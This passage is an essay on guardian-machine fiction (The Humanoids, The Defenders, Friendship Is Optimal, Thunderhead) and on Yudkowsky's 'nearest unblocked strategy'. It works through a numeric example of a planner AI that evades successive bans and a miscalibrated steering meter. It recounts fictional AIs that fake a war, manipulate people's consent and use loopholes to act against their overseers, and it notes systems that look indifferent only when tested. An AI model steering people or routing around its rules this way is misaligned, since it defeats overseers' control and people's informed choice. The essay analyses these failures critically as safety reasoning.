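Ironsmith accepted the humanoids before they had any need to change him, so his opinion is his own and deserves some weight. The agreement of all the other free people is no further evidence in the humanoids' favor, because the humanoids decided who stayed free. Suppose that one person in a hundred likes the humanoids from the start, and that they leave only those people alone. A visitor who avoided anyone on euphoride and interviewed only the people who were still free would hear only praise.

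Williamson returned to the problem in *The Humanoid Touch* (1980), where, he told McCaffery, he had "tried to work out an alternative". According to Fantasy Literature's *The Humanoid Touch by Jack Williamson*, the ending is again ambiguously happy, and readers have to decide whether drugged bliss is better or worse than a life of unaided struggle. Near the end, a humanoid argues that democracies are suicidal because they develop too much high technology and "aggressive individualism". Readers can judge that claim against what they know of democracies, without trusting the happiness of anyone the humanoids have treated.

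## Why does forbidding one means of influence leave others open?

The rebels' clause in *The Humanoids* would have stopped the machines from forcing euphoride on anyone but left them free to talk people into asking for it. Rules that ban a method often fail this way because the machine still has the goal that the method served. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI safety, described the problem in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital. A nearest unblocked strategy is the best remaining way to reach a goal once the preferred way is forbidden.

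Suppose designers dislike the action that best serves their machine's goal, so they add a penalty that they think covers every action like it. The machine then turns to the next-best action, which may be almost the same but fall just outside the penalty. Some very early proposals for safe AI gave the machine the goal of making people happy. If designers forbid such a machine to give people heroin, it will very likely find another drug or trick that does much the same thing.

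A machine attempts whatever scores well on its goal, so any behavior that people notice and ban probably scored well, as a later forum post, *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, points out. Similar behaviors will often score well too, which is why the machine's replacement for a banned behavior tends to resemble it.

Yudkowsky expected a machine to keep finding substitutes for forbidden actions when three conditions hold: it chooses actions by their results or by some similar search, it works in a setting with too many options for anyone to list all the near-substitutes, and it lacks a full account of what people value, including what they disliked about the option they banned. In tic-tac-toe, a designer who forbids the center square can check the other eight and confirm that none works like the center. Chess has far too many positions for that, but a chess program has an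 exact definition of winning, so it doesn't meet the third condition. A machine that runs an economy would meet all three.

People do the same thing with laws. When a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses that care only about the letter of the law often switch to one that barely complies. Yudkowsky considered law-abiding people a poor analogy for an algorithm, but their behavior shows that the pattern occurs in practice.

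### Five ways to remove a factory owner

Suppose a guardian machine plans an economy, and the owner of one factory is campaigning to have it switched off. The machine wants him out of the industry. It can see five ways to go about this, and it scores each by how much good it expects to result:

- order him out (10)
- threaten him (9)
- withhold a warning that would save his business (8)
- license a more efficient rival nearby (7.5)
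- publish the case against him and let people decide (5)

With no rules in place, the machine orders him out. People object and ban such orders, then ban each new method as they discover it.

| Methods banned so far | What the machine does | Score | Cost of the latest ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Orders him out | 10 | |
| Orders | Threatens him | 9 | 1 |
| Orders and threats | Withholds a warning | 8 | 1 |
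| Those, and withheld warnings | Licenses a rival | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Those, and licensed rivals | Publishes the case | 5 | 2.5 |

A ban sets the machine back only by the difference between its best option and the next best. After three bans, it still achieves three-quarters of its goal, and the owner still loses his factory. Banning an option the machine wasn't going to use has no effect, so a ban on licensing rivals would make no difference if it came first.

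The bans also make the machine harder to catch, because people ban the methods they can see and tend to leave the hidden ones available. An owner who receives an order can appeal against it, and one who receives a threat can show it to a reporter. If a warning never comes, or a better factory opens nearby, as happened to Vrasayana, the owner may not know that anyone has done anything to him.

A real machine would also have far more than five options. Between ordering the owner out and threatening him, it might find the option of sending his bank a strongly worded recommendation, worth 9.8. The first ban would then reduce the value of its best available option by 0.2 instead of 1.

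A rule can also work for years before it fails. Suppose the machine has no power over factory licenses at first. People ban orders, threats and withheld warnings, so it publishes its case and leaves the decision to them, and everyone concludes that the rules are good enough. Then the government puts it in charge of the licenses, and it goes back to quietly removing owners. Yudkowsky worried most about this sequence, because a company that fixes the problems it can see today has little reason to ask what its system will do when it has more options.

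### Putting a price on steering

Instead of banning methods one by one, the designers could penalize steering as such, meaning any attempt to bring about the result while bypassing people's own informed decision. The machine would subtract the same penalty, p, from its score for orders, threats, withheld warnings and licensed rivals, and nothing from its score for publishing the case. The open option wins when even the best of the others falls below it:

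10 − p < 5, so p must be more than 5.

A smaller penalty gives the machine no reason to prefer a gentler method, because it lowers the scores of all four equally. If p is 4 and there are no bans, the machine orders the owner out, because 10 − 4 is 6, which is still more than 5. But a smaller penalty can work when combined with bans. If people have already banned orders, threats and withheld warnings, the best remaining form of steering scores 7.5, so any penalty above 2.5 is enough.

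The main advantage of a general penalty is that it covers methods nobody has thought of. With p set at 6, the score for the letter to the bank drops from 9.8 to 3.8 without a rule about banks.

But the penalty has to grow with the stakes. Suppose the owner is about to cause a collapse ten times as serious as the machine first thought, so every score is ten times higher. Ordering him out is now worth 100 and publishing the case 50, and a penalty of 6 is too small to change the machine's choice. With a fixed penalty, the machine would be most willing to steer people in an emergency, or in anything it mistook for one.

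### What counts as steering?

All of this assumes that steering can be measured. Suppose the penalty is 6, but the meter detects only a third of the steering involved in licensing a rival, because approving factories looks like ordinary business.

| Method | Score | After a correct penalty | After the faulty meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order him out | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Threaten him | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Withhold a warning | 8 | 2 | 2 |
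| License a rival | 7.5 | 1.5 | **5.5** |
| Publish the case | 5 | **5** | 5 |

The machine licenses the rival. It doesn't need to make the meter give a false reading, because choosing the highest number leads it to the method whose influence the meter underestimates most.

A good meter of influence is hard to build because it must compare what people did with what they would have done otherwise, which depends on what the machine is assumed to do instead. Withholding a warning doesn't count as steering when compared with a machine that does nothing, but it counts heavily when compared with one that warns everybody. However, a machine that had to warn everybody of everything would send its owner so many messages that he might miss the one that mattered.

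The designers could instead ask about reasons, such as whether the machine would have licensed the rival if the owner had been friendly. No single case can answer that, but a set of records might. If the machine had licensed rivals near 12 out of 100 friendly owners and 30 out of 100 hostile ones, the hostile owners would have good reason to be suspicious. The auditors would still have to compare equally efficient factories, since owners who ignore good advice may run worse ones. They would also need to know which owners the machine considered hostile, and might have to get that information from the machine itself.

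Even publishing the case against the owner can steer people. The machine might be able to write fifty accurate reports on him and predict how people would vote after reading each one. If the predicted vote against him ranges from 40% to 80%, the machine will choose the report that gets 80%.

Yudkowsky made a similar point about the word "poisonous". The word is simple, but the set of molecules it covers is extremely complicated, and a list of examples won't describe it. "Steering" is also a simple word, and a machine that keeps finding new ways to steer people may not share their concept of steering, though it may seem perverse to them.

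Yudkowsky suggested listing what the machine may do rather than what it may not. This would rule out the letter to the bank, since nobody would think to list it. But approving efficient factories is an economic planner's job and would surely be on the list. A list of permitted actions therefore blocks unforeseen actions but not the misuse of ordinary powers, which is how Asimov's Machines mostly steer humanity.

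### Robots that fake a war

The robots in *The Defenders* (Dick, 1953) have a firm rule about human life but apparently none against lying. Americans and Soviets have lived underground for eight years while robots called leadys fight a nuclear war for them on the surface. The people below work long shifts making weapons to send up. Franks, a security officer, notices that a leady straight from the battlefield isn't radioactive, and he leads a small party to the surface.

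They find farmhouses, woods and a crowing rooster. The leadys had stopped the war as soon as everyone went below. They could find no purpose for it except as an outlet for hatred, which they expected to wear out in time. Since then they have destroyed the weapons on arrival and sent down photographs of model cities in ruins as news. The people below have seen San Francisco in ruins many times, though the real city is intact.

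The story fits the model closely once the men arrive. The leadys tell them that the surface is lethal and that a Soviet attack is coming. When the men insist on staying, the leadys surround them and start taking them back to the tunnel. Twelve armed soldiers then come up to the surface, and the leadys' leader admits that force would be absurd, since leadys may not injure people. The soldiers open fire anyway and destroy many of them. Later, Franks orders the remaining leadys away from the tunnel so he can go down and organize a return to war. One answers "As you wish," and they step aside, but they have already fused the tunnel shut with bombs they placed there long before.

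During the visit, the men's disbelief and the soldiers' guns take away the leadys' options one at a time, as new bans would, though no one adds a rule. Each time, the leadys fall back on the next method. They obey Franks's last order only when obeying it no longer affects the outcome.

Franks is also wrong about the rule when he says that people built the leadys so that "they can't lay hands on us". The leadys are ready to march three men to a lift, and a leady's metal foot comes down on one man's arm during the fight. The rule evidently forbids injury but not restraint.

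If the leadys had been forbidden to lie, the people below would have known that the surface was safe, but they might still not have been free. The leadys could seal the tunnels, and they thought that people who knew the truth would go on fighting. Their nearest unblocked strategy would probably have been to seal everyone in at the start and tell them why.

### A machine that needs a yes

In *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), a long piece of fan fiction published under the pseudonym Iceman, the machine has a rule about consent. A programmer called Hanna builds an AI, Celest-A.I., to run an online game based on the cartoon *My Little Pony*. Its one goal is to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". It works out how to move human minds into the game permanently, which destroys their bodies, and it wants everybody to move.

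According to the TV Tropes page on *Friendship is Optimal*, Celest-A.I. may not coerce anyone and must have the person's consent. But the consent need not be informed or sober, and the machine follows its program's definition of coercion. It persuades David, a lonely student, by talking about how badly he does with women. Lars, an executive, dislikes the idea. He agrees after the machine serves him a virtual beer that seems to put a lot of real alcohol into his blood.

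Celest-A.I. also needs permission to alter a person's mind. Lars spends a miserable first month as a pony, then learns that the machine could have altered him to enjoy it. He asks why it didn't arrange things so that he would want to be altered, and it stares at him until he realizes that it did. He would have refused if it had asked on the first day, so it let him be unhappy until he asked for the change himself.

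The consent rule does have some effect, since the last man on Earth never agrees and dies in his own body. But as people leave for the game, their essential jobs go undone, so life outside gets worse and those who remain have more reason to agree. Celest-A.I. also removes possible competitors by persuading programmers who know how to build a rival AI to move into the game. In the terms of the factory example, the ban on coercion delays Celest-A.I. by a few decades and loses it a handful of people at most.

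The fan fiction is weaker evidence for the theory than "The Defenders" is. TV Tropes lists concern about AI safety among Iceman's reasons for writing, so it is unsurprising that the machine behaves as safety researchers feared. Dick wrote his story long before the nearest unblocked strategy had a name. Iceman's story is still useful because it shows in detail how a machine might follow "get consent", which sounds like a rule about respecting people, by treating consent as one more thing to obtain.

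### An AI barred from one institution

Neal Shusterman's novel *Thunderhead* (2018) has the strongest non-interference clause of the three. The Thunderhead is an AI that runs almost everything on a future Earth without poverty, crime or natural death. Officials called scythes limit the population by choosing people to kill, which they call gleaning. The scythes govern themselves. In a passage in Simon & Schuster's reading guide, the Thunderhead acknowledges, "under no circumstances may I take action against the scythedom".

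This clause puts a whole institution out of the Thunderhead's reach, rather than banning one method. The Thunderhead has cameras on every street and can watch scythes commit murder for their friends, but it may not even comment. When it learns of a plot to kill two decent scythes, Curie and Anastasia, it can't warn them or send its peace officers.

The Thunderhead turns to Greyson Tolliver, an 18-year-old who is training to work for it and who loves it because it more or less raised him. In SuperSummary's *Thunderhead*, an agent named Traxler calls Greyson in to "remind" him of the ban. Traxler tells him that there is a "credible threat" to the two scythes and that a student who warned them would be permanently expelled. Traxler seems to be doing more than explaining the rules, because Stacy's *What happened in Thunderhead?* recounts that when Greyson says he wouldn't know where to find the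 scythes, Traxler tells him where they live.

Greyson saves them by running in front of their car before it reaches a bomb. He dies, doctors revive him, and his academy expels him. The Thunderhead then marks him as an "unsavory", a troublemaker it may not speak to. A vocabulary list for *Thunderhead* quotes the novel's explanation that "not even the Thunderhead could escape its own law". The Thunderhead finds a way around this ban too. Greyson needs a parole officer, who turns out to be Traxler, and Traxler encourages him to mix with other unsavories in places the cameras don't reach.

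The Thunderhead can also use the clause itself. Rowan, a failed apprentice, is hunting down corrupt scythes and burning their bodies so that nobody can revive them. The Thunderhead stops ordinary people from attacking each other, so the regional head of the scythes asks why it won't look for Rowan. Its representative answers that Rowan counts as a scythe and is therefore outside its jurisdiction, even though the scythes had refused to make him one. By classifying him as a scythe, the Thunderhead gets a result it probably likes without doing anything.

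The Thunderhead has the same freedom with "unsavory", a category it invented. It may not speak to unsavories, but it decides who they are. At the end of the book it labels all of humanity unsavory, and in the sequel, as Kirkus Reviews describes it, the Thunderhead speaks only to Greyson, who has become a religious leader. The ban on speaking to unsavories has thus left this one young man as the only channel for its advice.

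Even so, the clause hinders the Thunderhead much more than the consent rule hinders Celest-A.I. The Thunderhead gets a warning to two scythes, but Greyson loses his career as a result, and the Thunderhead has to watch a much more dangerous scythe, Goddard, return and campaign for high office. Putting an institution off limits removes nearly all the high-scoring options at once and leaves a few indirect ones that depend on other people, such as Greyson, who could have gone home and done nothing.

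Shusterman told Publishers Weekly that the Thunderhead "truly is benevolent", and that he had to resist making it a villain. It looks for gaps in its rules because it cares about two people in danger, and most readers will side with it. A rule that allowed only this exception would be hard to write.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel discussed building a real guardian machine. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines improve too quickly for people to follow. The AI Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would hold back dangerous technologies while people learned how to build more powerful AI safely. Goertzel considered it a serious option but did not insist that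 it was the right one.

The design includes several restrictions on the Nanny:

- It would be strongly inclined against changing its own goals or raising its own intelligence quickly.
- It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- It would strongly avoid actions with results that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance.
- It would have to keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggested that it was misinterpreting its goals.

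The rule about majorities is better than anything in the three stories. It works like a penalty on steering, because it covers any method most people would object to, including methods nobody has listed. In the factory example, it would probably forbid ordering the owner out, threatening him, or withholding the warning.

A rule against doing anything people would oppose if they knew about it would probably not stop the Nanny from licensing a rival to a critic's factory. Most people like cheaper goods, and few would oppose a more efficient factory, but they might well oppose the same factory if they knew the Nanny had approved it to ruin a critic. The rule's effect therefore depends on whether the Nanny must imagine people knowing its reasons as well as its actions. It also depends on how popular the critic is, because the rule doesn't protect him at all if the public dislikes him enough.

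The Nanny could also change what people would oppose. Through its influence over daily life, it could produce documentaries and school lessons about factories that ignored good advice and caused disasters. Most people wouldn't object to these, and after twenty years of them, most might not object to ordering the owner out, so the Nanny could remove him without ever breaking the rule.

Goertzel's other restrictions also leave gaps. A large enough emergency could outweigh an inclination against something. The duty to listen to thoughtful people leaves the Nanny to judge who is thoughtful and whether they are right. The 200-year limit is much firmer, since anyone can check whether the time is up, and it restricts the Nanny's power whatever methods it uses. But the Nanny would supervise AI research for most of those two centuries, so it would greatly influence which successors were available.

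### A machine with nothing at stake

All of these machines look for gaps because they care how things turn out. A designer could reasonably propose building a guardian that doesn't care. If the machine gave all five ways of dealing with the factory owner the same score, a ban wouldn't lower the score it could get, so it would have no reason to look for a substitute. This would remove the condition that Yudkowsky put first, the search for actions that lead to a goal.

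The reply is correct as far as it goes, but it requires more than a machine with no opinion of the owner. Suppose the machine has no feelings about him and wants only to produce steel, and his factory would make 2% more under somebody else. The machine then has a reason to remove him. It would also have a reason if he were likely to switch it off, since it could no longer produce steel.

The designers could tell the machine to score every plan as if the owner were certain to keep his job. Licensing a rival would then get credit for cheaper goods but none for driving him out, and withholding the warning would probably get no credit at all. This is promising because it removes the machine's motive to drive him out instead of forbidding particular methods. But the designers would also have to list everything else the machine should treat as fixed, such as who wins elections, what people believe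 about the machine, and whether anyone switches it off. That list would be shorter than a list of forbidden methods, but it would still have to be complete. If it left out the owner's bank, the machine could still have a reason to influence the bank.

They would also need to check that the machine no longer favored any outcome. A system trained by rewarding good results might keep pursuing them whatever its instructions were, and it would look indifferent in any test where it had nothing to gain.

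Yudkowsky described another kind of machine that would make gaps less dangerous, because it would keep checking new methods with its users, hide nothing from them and let them edit its goals. The factory owner would be much safer if the machine had to ask before licensing a rival to put him out of business. Yudkowsky didn't want anyone to rely on this, and it requires the machine to put staying correctable above the economy it protects.

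A guardian can't be wholly indifferent, because its task is to care whether people come to harm. A machine with a narrower task, such as the fly-catching robot bird in "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him", can be. But the bird served the two Georges' plan, so people would still have to ask who was using the indifferent machine, and for what.

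## If people are better off, what have they lost?

At the end of "The Evitable Conflict", Susan Calvin doubts that people lose anything when a guardian machine interferes, as those who try to limit one assume they do. Stephen Byerley protests that, if she is right about the Machines, mankind has lost its say in its own future. "It never had any, really," she answers. She says people were always at the mercy of the climate, the fortunes of war, and economic forces they did not understand. Now the Machines understand those forces, and all conflicts are finally "evitable", or avoidable.

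### Did people ever have a say?

Calvin's answer is short, but it contains a whole argument:

1. People have a say in their future only if they understand and control the forces that shape it.
2. They have never understood or controlled those forces.
3. They therefore never had a say, and the Machines cannot have taken it from them.
4. The Machines do understand the forces, and use them for people's good.
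5. People have therefore gained peace and plenty and lost nothing.

Byerley himself gives evidence for the second step earlier in Asimov's story, when he describes centuries of wars over which family should rule Europe, whether it should be Catholic or Protestant, and which empire should own which colonies. He says each quarrel seemed to require force, but force never settled it, and it faded when circumstances changed.

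One of his examples supports the other side, though. He says the colonial wars ended when nationalism spread and the people outside Europe "decided" that they could live comfortably without European rulers. They didn't control nationalism, but their choice changed who governed them. Calvin's first step sets the standard too high, because a farmer who cannot control the rain still decides what to plant. People can have more or less say in their future, so they could have had a little and lost most of it.

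Calvin also likens living under the Machines to living under the weather, but a planner can respond to what people do in a way that weather doesn't. Suppose a farmer loses 30 tons of grain in a dry year, then digs a reservoir that saves 20 of them. The reservoir won't make the next drought any longer, so he keeps the 20 tons. But a planner that wants his farm to produce less can see the reservoir and cut his share of the river to match, so that his work gains him nothing. Markets fall somewhere in between. Rivals may respond to his better harvest, and the price may drop, but nobody is trying to keep his output at a particular level.

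People can also learn about the weather, as they have about disease. For most of history nobody knew that the tsetse fly and the Anopheles mosquito spread disease. Researchers found out, with nothing trying to mislead them, and Lincoln Ngoma, who administers the Tropic Region, boasts that his people have wiped out both insects. The Machine, by contrast, refused to explain the surplus steel, in Calvin's view to spare people's pride. Asking again won't help, and a Machine that can predict executives can probably predict investigators too.

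She could fairly reply that a planner, unlike a drought, can be kind. People can also complain to a planner and argue with it, but the Machines prevent this by keeping their plans secret.

### Four officials

None of the four regional administrators has heard Calvin's theory, and each has found a different way to live with a Machine.

Ching Hso-lin, in the East, calls his job largely a sinecure because the Machine does all the work. On his office wall he keeps a huge map of his Region beside an old hand-drawn one of the acre or two of farmland where his grandfather was born. His great-grandfather died in the Japanese invasion of China and his grandfather lived through a civil war, and only their own children cared. Ching now looks after the economic welfare of half the people on Earth. His family history is the best support for Calvin's argument, because before the Machines came his family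 had almost no say in anything and a great deal to fear.

Ngoma regards the Machine as a convenience. He says his Region could manage without it, "Maybe not as well. Maybe not as quickly." When the Society for Humanity's charge that the Machines destroy initiative comes up, he asks Byerley whether Capital City, the bright new town outside his window, looks as if it lacks initiative. It doesn't look that way, but nobody in the Tropics has tried going without the Machine, and if Calvin is right, the Machine would treat the attempt as a danger to humanity.

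Madame Szegeczowska, in Europe, has accepted decline. As she understands the Machine's advice, Europe should be an economic appendage of the North, and she says this doesn't matter. She compares Europe to Greece under the Romans, which had peace, philosophy and art for some four hundred years. She says of that period, "It was a sort of death, but it was restful." Byerley points out that Rome fell. She answers that there are no barbarians left, and he says that people can be their own barbarians.

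Hiram Mackenzie, in the North, thinks of the Machine as a tool and believes able people are as valuable as ever, because they still have to discover new data, invent new concepts and think of the right questions. He knows more about the Machines than the other three, but Calvin's theory undermines his view the most. She believes the Machines go beyond "direct answer to our direct questions" and respond to the state of the world and to human psychology as a whole. People who choose the questions have considerable control over a machine that only answers them, but much less over one that also acts on matters nobody asked about.

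### Mill's good despot

Nearly a century before Asimov's story, the philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic objection to paternalism, the practice of overriding or shaping people's choices for their own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), he held that society may compel a person only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant" for compulsion, though it is a good reason to argue with him, persuade him or plead with him.

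The humanoids plainly violate Mill's principle when they take away Aurora Underhill's needles. The Machines are a harder case. In Calvin's account, they ruined Vrasayana, the iodine manufacturer, to prevent an economic collapse that would hurt other people, and preventing harm to others is the only ground Mill accepted for compulsion. They also didn't compel him to do anything. But the alternatives to compulsion that Mill recommended are all done openly, so the person can answer back. Withholding a warning is neither compulsion nor persuasion, and it is unclear whether Mill's principle forbids it.

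The principle applies more easily to Calvin's speculation that the machines might secretly move humanity toward farming or castes, which would override people's wishes for their own good.

Mill thought that a mature person was entitled to interpret experience "in his own way". Someone defending the Machines could reply that Mill was writing about adults and that everybody is a child next to a Machine, but people do not stop being mature because something cleverer exists.

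Mill had a further reason, which covers secret steering as well as force. He thought judgment, like a muscle, improves only with use. Someone might be "guided in some good path, and kept out of harm's way" without using judgment, but Mill asked what that person would be worth as a human being. He imagined automatons in human form that could build houses, grow corn, try legal cases and say prayers, and thought exchanging people for them would be a considerable loss. The humanoids serve people instead of replacing them, but Underhill's daughter Gay, who gives up the violin because the machines play so well, is still losing the kind of thing Mill valued.

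In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill attacked the common saying that a good despot would make the best government. Such a ruler would need to be all-seeing as well as good, with detailed knowledge of every branch of administration in every district. Mill doubted that anyone would agree to do the job. He then supposed the difficulty solved and described something very close to the Machines: "superhuman mental activity managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people".

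Mill expected people under a good despot to deteriorate. Most would not bother to think about public questions if their thinking had no effect, and would turn to their material interests and private amusements. A nation that had once been free, like Greece or Rome, would decline within a few generations. He considered a good despotism more harmful than a bad one in an advanced country, because it drains people of the energy to resist. He wrote that the mild rule of Augustus prepared the Romans for Tiberius.

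Szegeczowska knows much the same history and finds it restful. Her Region seems to confirm Mill's prediction and Ngoma's seems to refute it, but neither is good evidence. Ching says the Machine has been operating in earnest for only a decade. Europe's population has been falling for half a century, so the Machines did not start its decline. And ten busy years in the Tropics are weak evidence about a process that Mill expected to take generations.

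Mill allowed a temporary dictatorship in an extreme emergency, if the dictator used the power to remove whatever kept the nation from being free. The Machines in "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him" come fairly close to meeting these conditions, since they solved an ecological crisis and then withdrew, but the Machines that Calvin calls "inevitable" from now on do not, because their control isn't temporary.

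### The kindly master

Mill also considered a despot who allowed a free press and elected councils, and mostly let people govern themselves. He wrote that these people could never forget they were free only by the despot's permission and were legally slaves, "though of a prudent, or indulgent, master".

The contemporary philosopher Philip Pettit starts from a similar figure, taken from ancient Rome. In an interview with Persuasion, he explained that for the Romans, having a master made a person unfree, and that they illustrated this with a slave whose master was kind and gentle. Pettit (2026) writes in *Domination and Subordination* that the slave is unfree no matter how much latitude the master gives. His ideal is non-domination, which a person has when nobody else holds unchecked power over him, even power that is used kindly or never used.

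Pettit's modern example is Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald denies her nothing and does not interfere with her choices, but he has great power over her, according to Prospect's *Just Freedom by Philip Pettit*. Pettit thinks most people would hesitate to call her free.

Non-domination is the most direct answer to Calvin. A drought can ruin a farmer, but it cannot be his master because it has no will, whereas the Machines, as she describes them, have something like a will. Non-domination also covers people whom Mill's principle misses. The Machines may never have interfered with Ngoma, but he keeps his position only as long as they see no danger in him.

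Pettit's standard fits Williamson's characters even better. Frank Ironsmith, whom the humanoids see no need to restrict, is in Nora's position. Sledge was unfree by this standard even while he had his private exemption, because the humanoids could end it, as they did when he threatened the Prime Directive.

After his brain surgery Sledge says he is happy, and the humanoids have little reason to interfere with him again, because he no longer wants anything they would forbid. On Pettit's view the operation did not make him freer, since the humanoids have as much power over him as before. It might have made him freer if freedom only meant being left alone.

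Unlike a kind master, who may turn cruel, a Machine cannot stop following the First Law. A defender of the Machines could argue that this checks their power, and the difference would matter a great deal to a slave. But the humanoids follow their rule just as faithfully. Neither author gives people the two things they need for a rule to protect them: a way to find out when the master has broken or misread it, and a way to make him stop.

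Another objection is that non-domination is too demanding a standard. Enough of anyone's neighbors, acting together, could overpower him, so perhaps nobody has ever been free. This is probably the best philosophical version of Calvin's claim that people never had a say. Pettit can reply that domination comes in degrees and reduces freedom in proportion. The neighbors would first have to agree on a plan and might end up in court afterward. The Machines face neither obstacle. The dispute continues, and Pettit notes that the philosopher Niko Kolodny has challenged the role Pettit gives non-domination in deciding what the state should do.

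### The fox and the grapes

Sledge's happiness raises a different problem. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just arrangement if the arrangement may have shaped those wants. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If only his preferences count, he loses nothing by going without. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor reason for keeping them from him. Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences.

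A guardian that aims to satisfy people could make use of them. Suppose Aurora wants ten things and has six:

share of wants satisfied = things she has ÷ things she wants = 6 ÷ 10 = 60%

The guardian can reach 100% by giving her the other four things she wants or by getting her to stop wanting them, which may be much easier. The preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes* considers the extreme case in which people's preferences adapt without limit. Anything done to them would then satisfy them, so a rule to satisfy people would give no guidance.

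Sledge does not strictly fit Elster's definition of adaptive preferences. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster meant an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Sledge stopped hating the Prime Directive because the humanoids operated on him, not through such a reaction. But Elster's broader complaint in *The Market and the Forum* (1986) does apply to him. Elster argued that people are less autonomous when their wants come from adaptation, conformity or similar processes, because the source of the change lies outside them.

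Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agreed with the complaint but found the explanation lacking. Elster never gave a positive account of autonomy, and he had no clear way to separate the fox from someone who knowingly learns to want what he can have, such as a runner with a bad knee who takes up swimming. Pointing out that the fox's change is unconscious isn't enough, since hunger and sleepiness usually have unconscious origins too. Colburn argued that the fox is under covert influence, meaning that he cannot be aware of the explanation for his preference. Sledge fits this description well, because the operation removed the memories he would need to understand his change of heart.

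If Calvin is right, Szegeczowska's contentment is partly her own doing and partly the Machines'. She knows that Europe depends on the North and has deliberately made her peace with it. She is also consoled by the sale of the Almaden mines to local buyers, but she does not know that the Machines may have arranged it.

Calvin could also appeal to Elster. She says that people trust only what they are used to and would fight change out of "ignorant prejudices". Elster's list of suspect influences includes an unreasonable resistance to novelty, alongside adaptation. Perhaps the wish to run one's own affairs is a habit left over from a time when nobody better was available to run them. To find out, people would have to compare the two arrangements openly and hear the reasons for each, which the Machines' secrecy prevents. Elster took seriously the idea that this kind of public discussion can improve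 what people want, although he had doubts about how it would work in practice.

### What the Machines have to offer

These objections can seem minor compared with famine. Byerley says that "waste and famine are words in history books" and that the Machines have ended war. The harm the story shows is that a few executives end up with worse jobs. If the only alternative to the Machines is a final war, refusing them will not preserve anyone's say in the future.

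The Polish writer Stanisław Lem, in his study of science fiction, *Fantastyka i futurologia*, praised the story's central theme on empirical grounds and for its value in thinking about the future. His praise doesn't imply that he wanted to live under the Machines, since someone can take them seriously as a possibility without wanting that.

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks made life under machines look attractive. His novels describe the Culture, a civilization of thirty trillion people in which artificial intelligences called Minds run the starships and many of the giant space habitats. Banks (1994) argued in *A Few Notes on the Culture* that a planned economy could be more productive than a market and morally better. In the Culture, nobody is poor or exploited, people live for three or four centuries, and nothing is compulsory.

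Unlike Asimov's planners, Banks's let people vote and leave. Banks thought that a good plan needs the "continual, intimate and decisive participation" of citizens in choosing its goals, and that every real planned economy had lacked this. In the Culture, anyone can call a vote on any issue, and everyone affected, human or machine, can take part. People can also leave. Before a war with the Idirans, another species, ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight, and the minority declared itself neutral. Many of its members never rejoined. In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", nobody gets to vote on whether humanity should return to farming, and no part of Earth is outside the four Machines' control.

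But Banks gave his utopia some uncomfortable details. Machines usually carry out and monitor the results of votes. The starships do not need their human occupants, whose status is "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when their guests suggest a detour, which sounds much like Pettit's kindly master. People who renounce the Culture lose its technology, and its agents supervise their arrival elsewhere and may intervene. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* says plainly that the Minds govern, and finds "dark places and puzzles" in the Culture.

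Banks also conceded part of Mill's point. He thought people whose obvious problems had all been solved would find mere enjoyment slightly empty and would need to feel useful, even if only through the good works that a small part of their civilization did on other worlds.

### What each side needs

Calvin and Byerley disagree about several things at once, some of them factual and some not.

| Question | Calvin needs this to be true | Byerley needs this to be true |
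|---|---|---|
| Peace | Only hidden control prevents a final war | People could keep the peace with less control, or with control they knew about |
| Judgment | The Machines know what is good for humanity | Some choices, such as farms or cities, depend on values that people must settle themselves |
| Secrecy | The truth would hurt people more than the deception does | People could bear the truth, and need it to catch mistakes |
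| Having a say | It matters only for the results it brings | It matters in itself, or keeps people capable of running their affairs |

Byerley could be right that having a say is valuable and still lose the argument if keeping it meant nuclear war. He is also an awkward defender of liberty, since he has just proposed barring the Society's members from every responsible job. Even if Calvin is right about peace, judgment and secrecy, she could be wrong that people have lost nothing. Peace may well be worth more than a say in the future, but to argue that, she would have to admit that people have lost that say.

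The Machines could have asked people whether they wanted to keep them. If people knew what Calvin suspects, voted to keep the Machines, and could reverse the decision later, the Machines would no longer hold unchecked power, and most of Pettit's objection would disappear. Mill would still worry about what happens to people who have no difficult decisions left to make.

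## Where do the stories mislead about real guardian machines?

Byerley calls the Machines' rule horrible and Calvin calls it wonderful, but both assume that the Machines are extremely good at their job. Asimov could decide that they were. Anyone who applies his story to real machines has to ask how much of its lesson depends on such choices.

### What a story can prove

When Eliezer Yudkowsky brought up advanced AI, people often answered him with *The Terminator* or Asimov's robots. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he accepted that hardly anyone takes a film for a prophecy, but he thought people treat it more like a case from history, as if the events had happened on another planet. He once did this himself, when someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that linking brains to computers would not make people much more capable. Yudkowsky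 replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realized he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

His main objection is that a forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes, while an author has to pick one. Authors also pick outcomes that make good stories, and a committee switching off a guardian machine would make a poor story, however likely it might be.

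The philosopher Catherine Elgin gives the best reason to take fiction seriously anyway: laboratory experiments are artificial too. In *Making Manifest* (2011), she describes how researchers test whether a chemical in plastic causes cancer by giving massive doses to genetically identical mice in identical surroundings. These artificial conditions remove other possible causes. Elgin has also argued that a work of fiction "selects and isolates", as Borstner and Todorović (2025) report in *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details*. Williamson does this when he rules out greed and malfunction in the humanoids. But he also decides what the humanoids do, whereas researchers can get results from the mice that they didn't expect.

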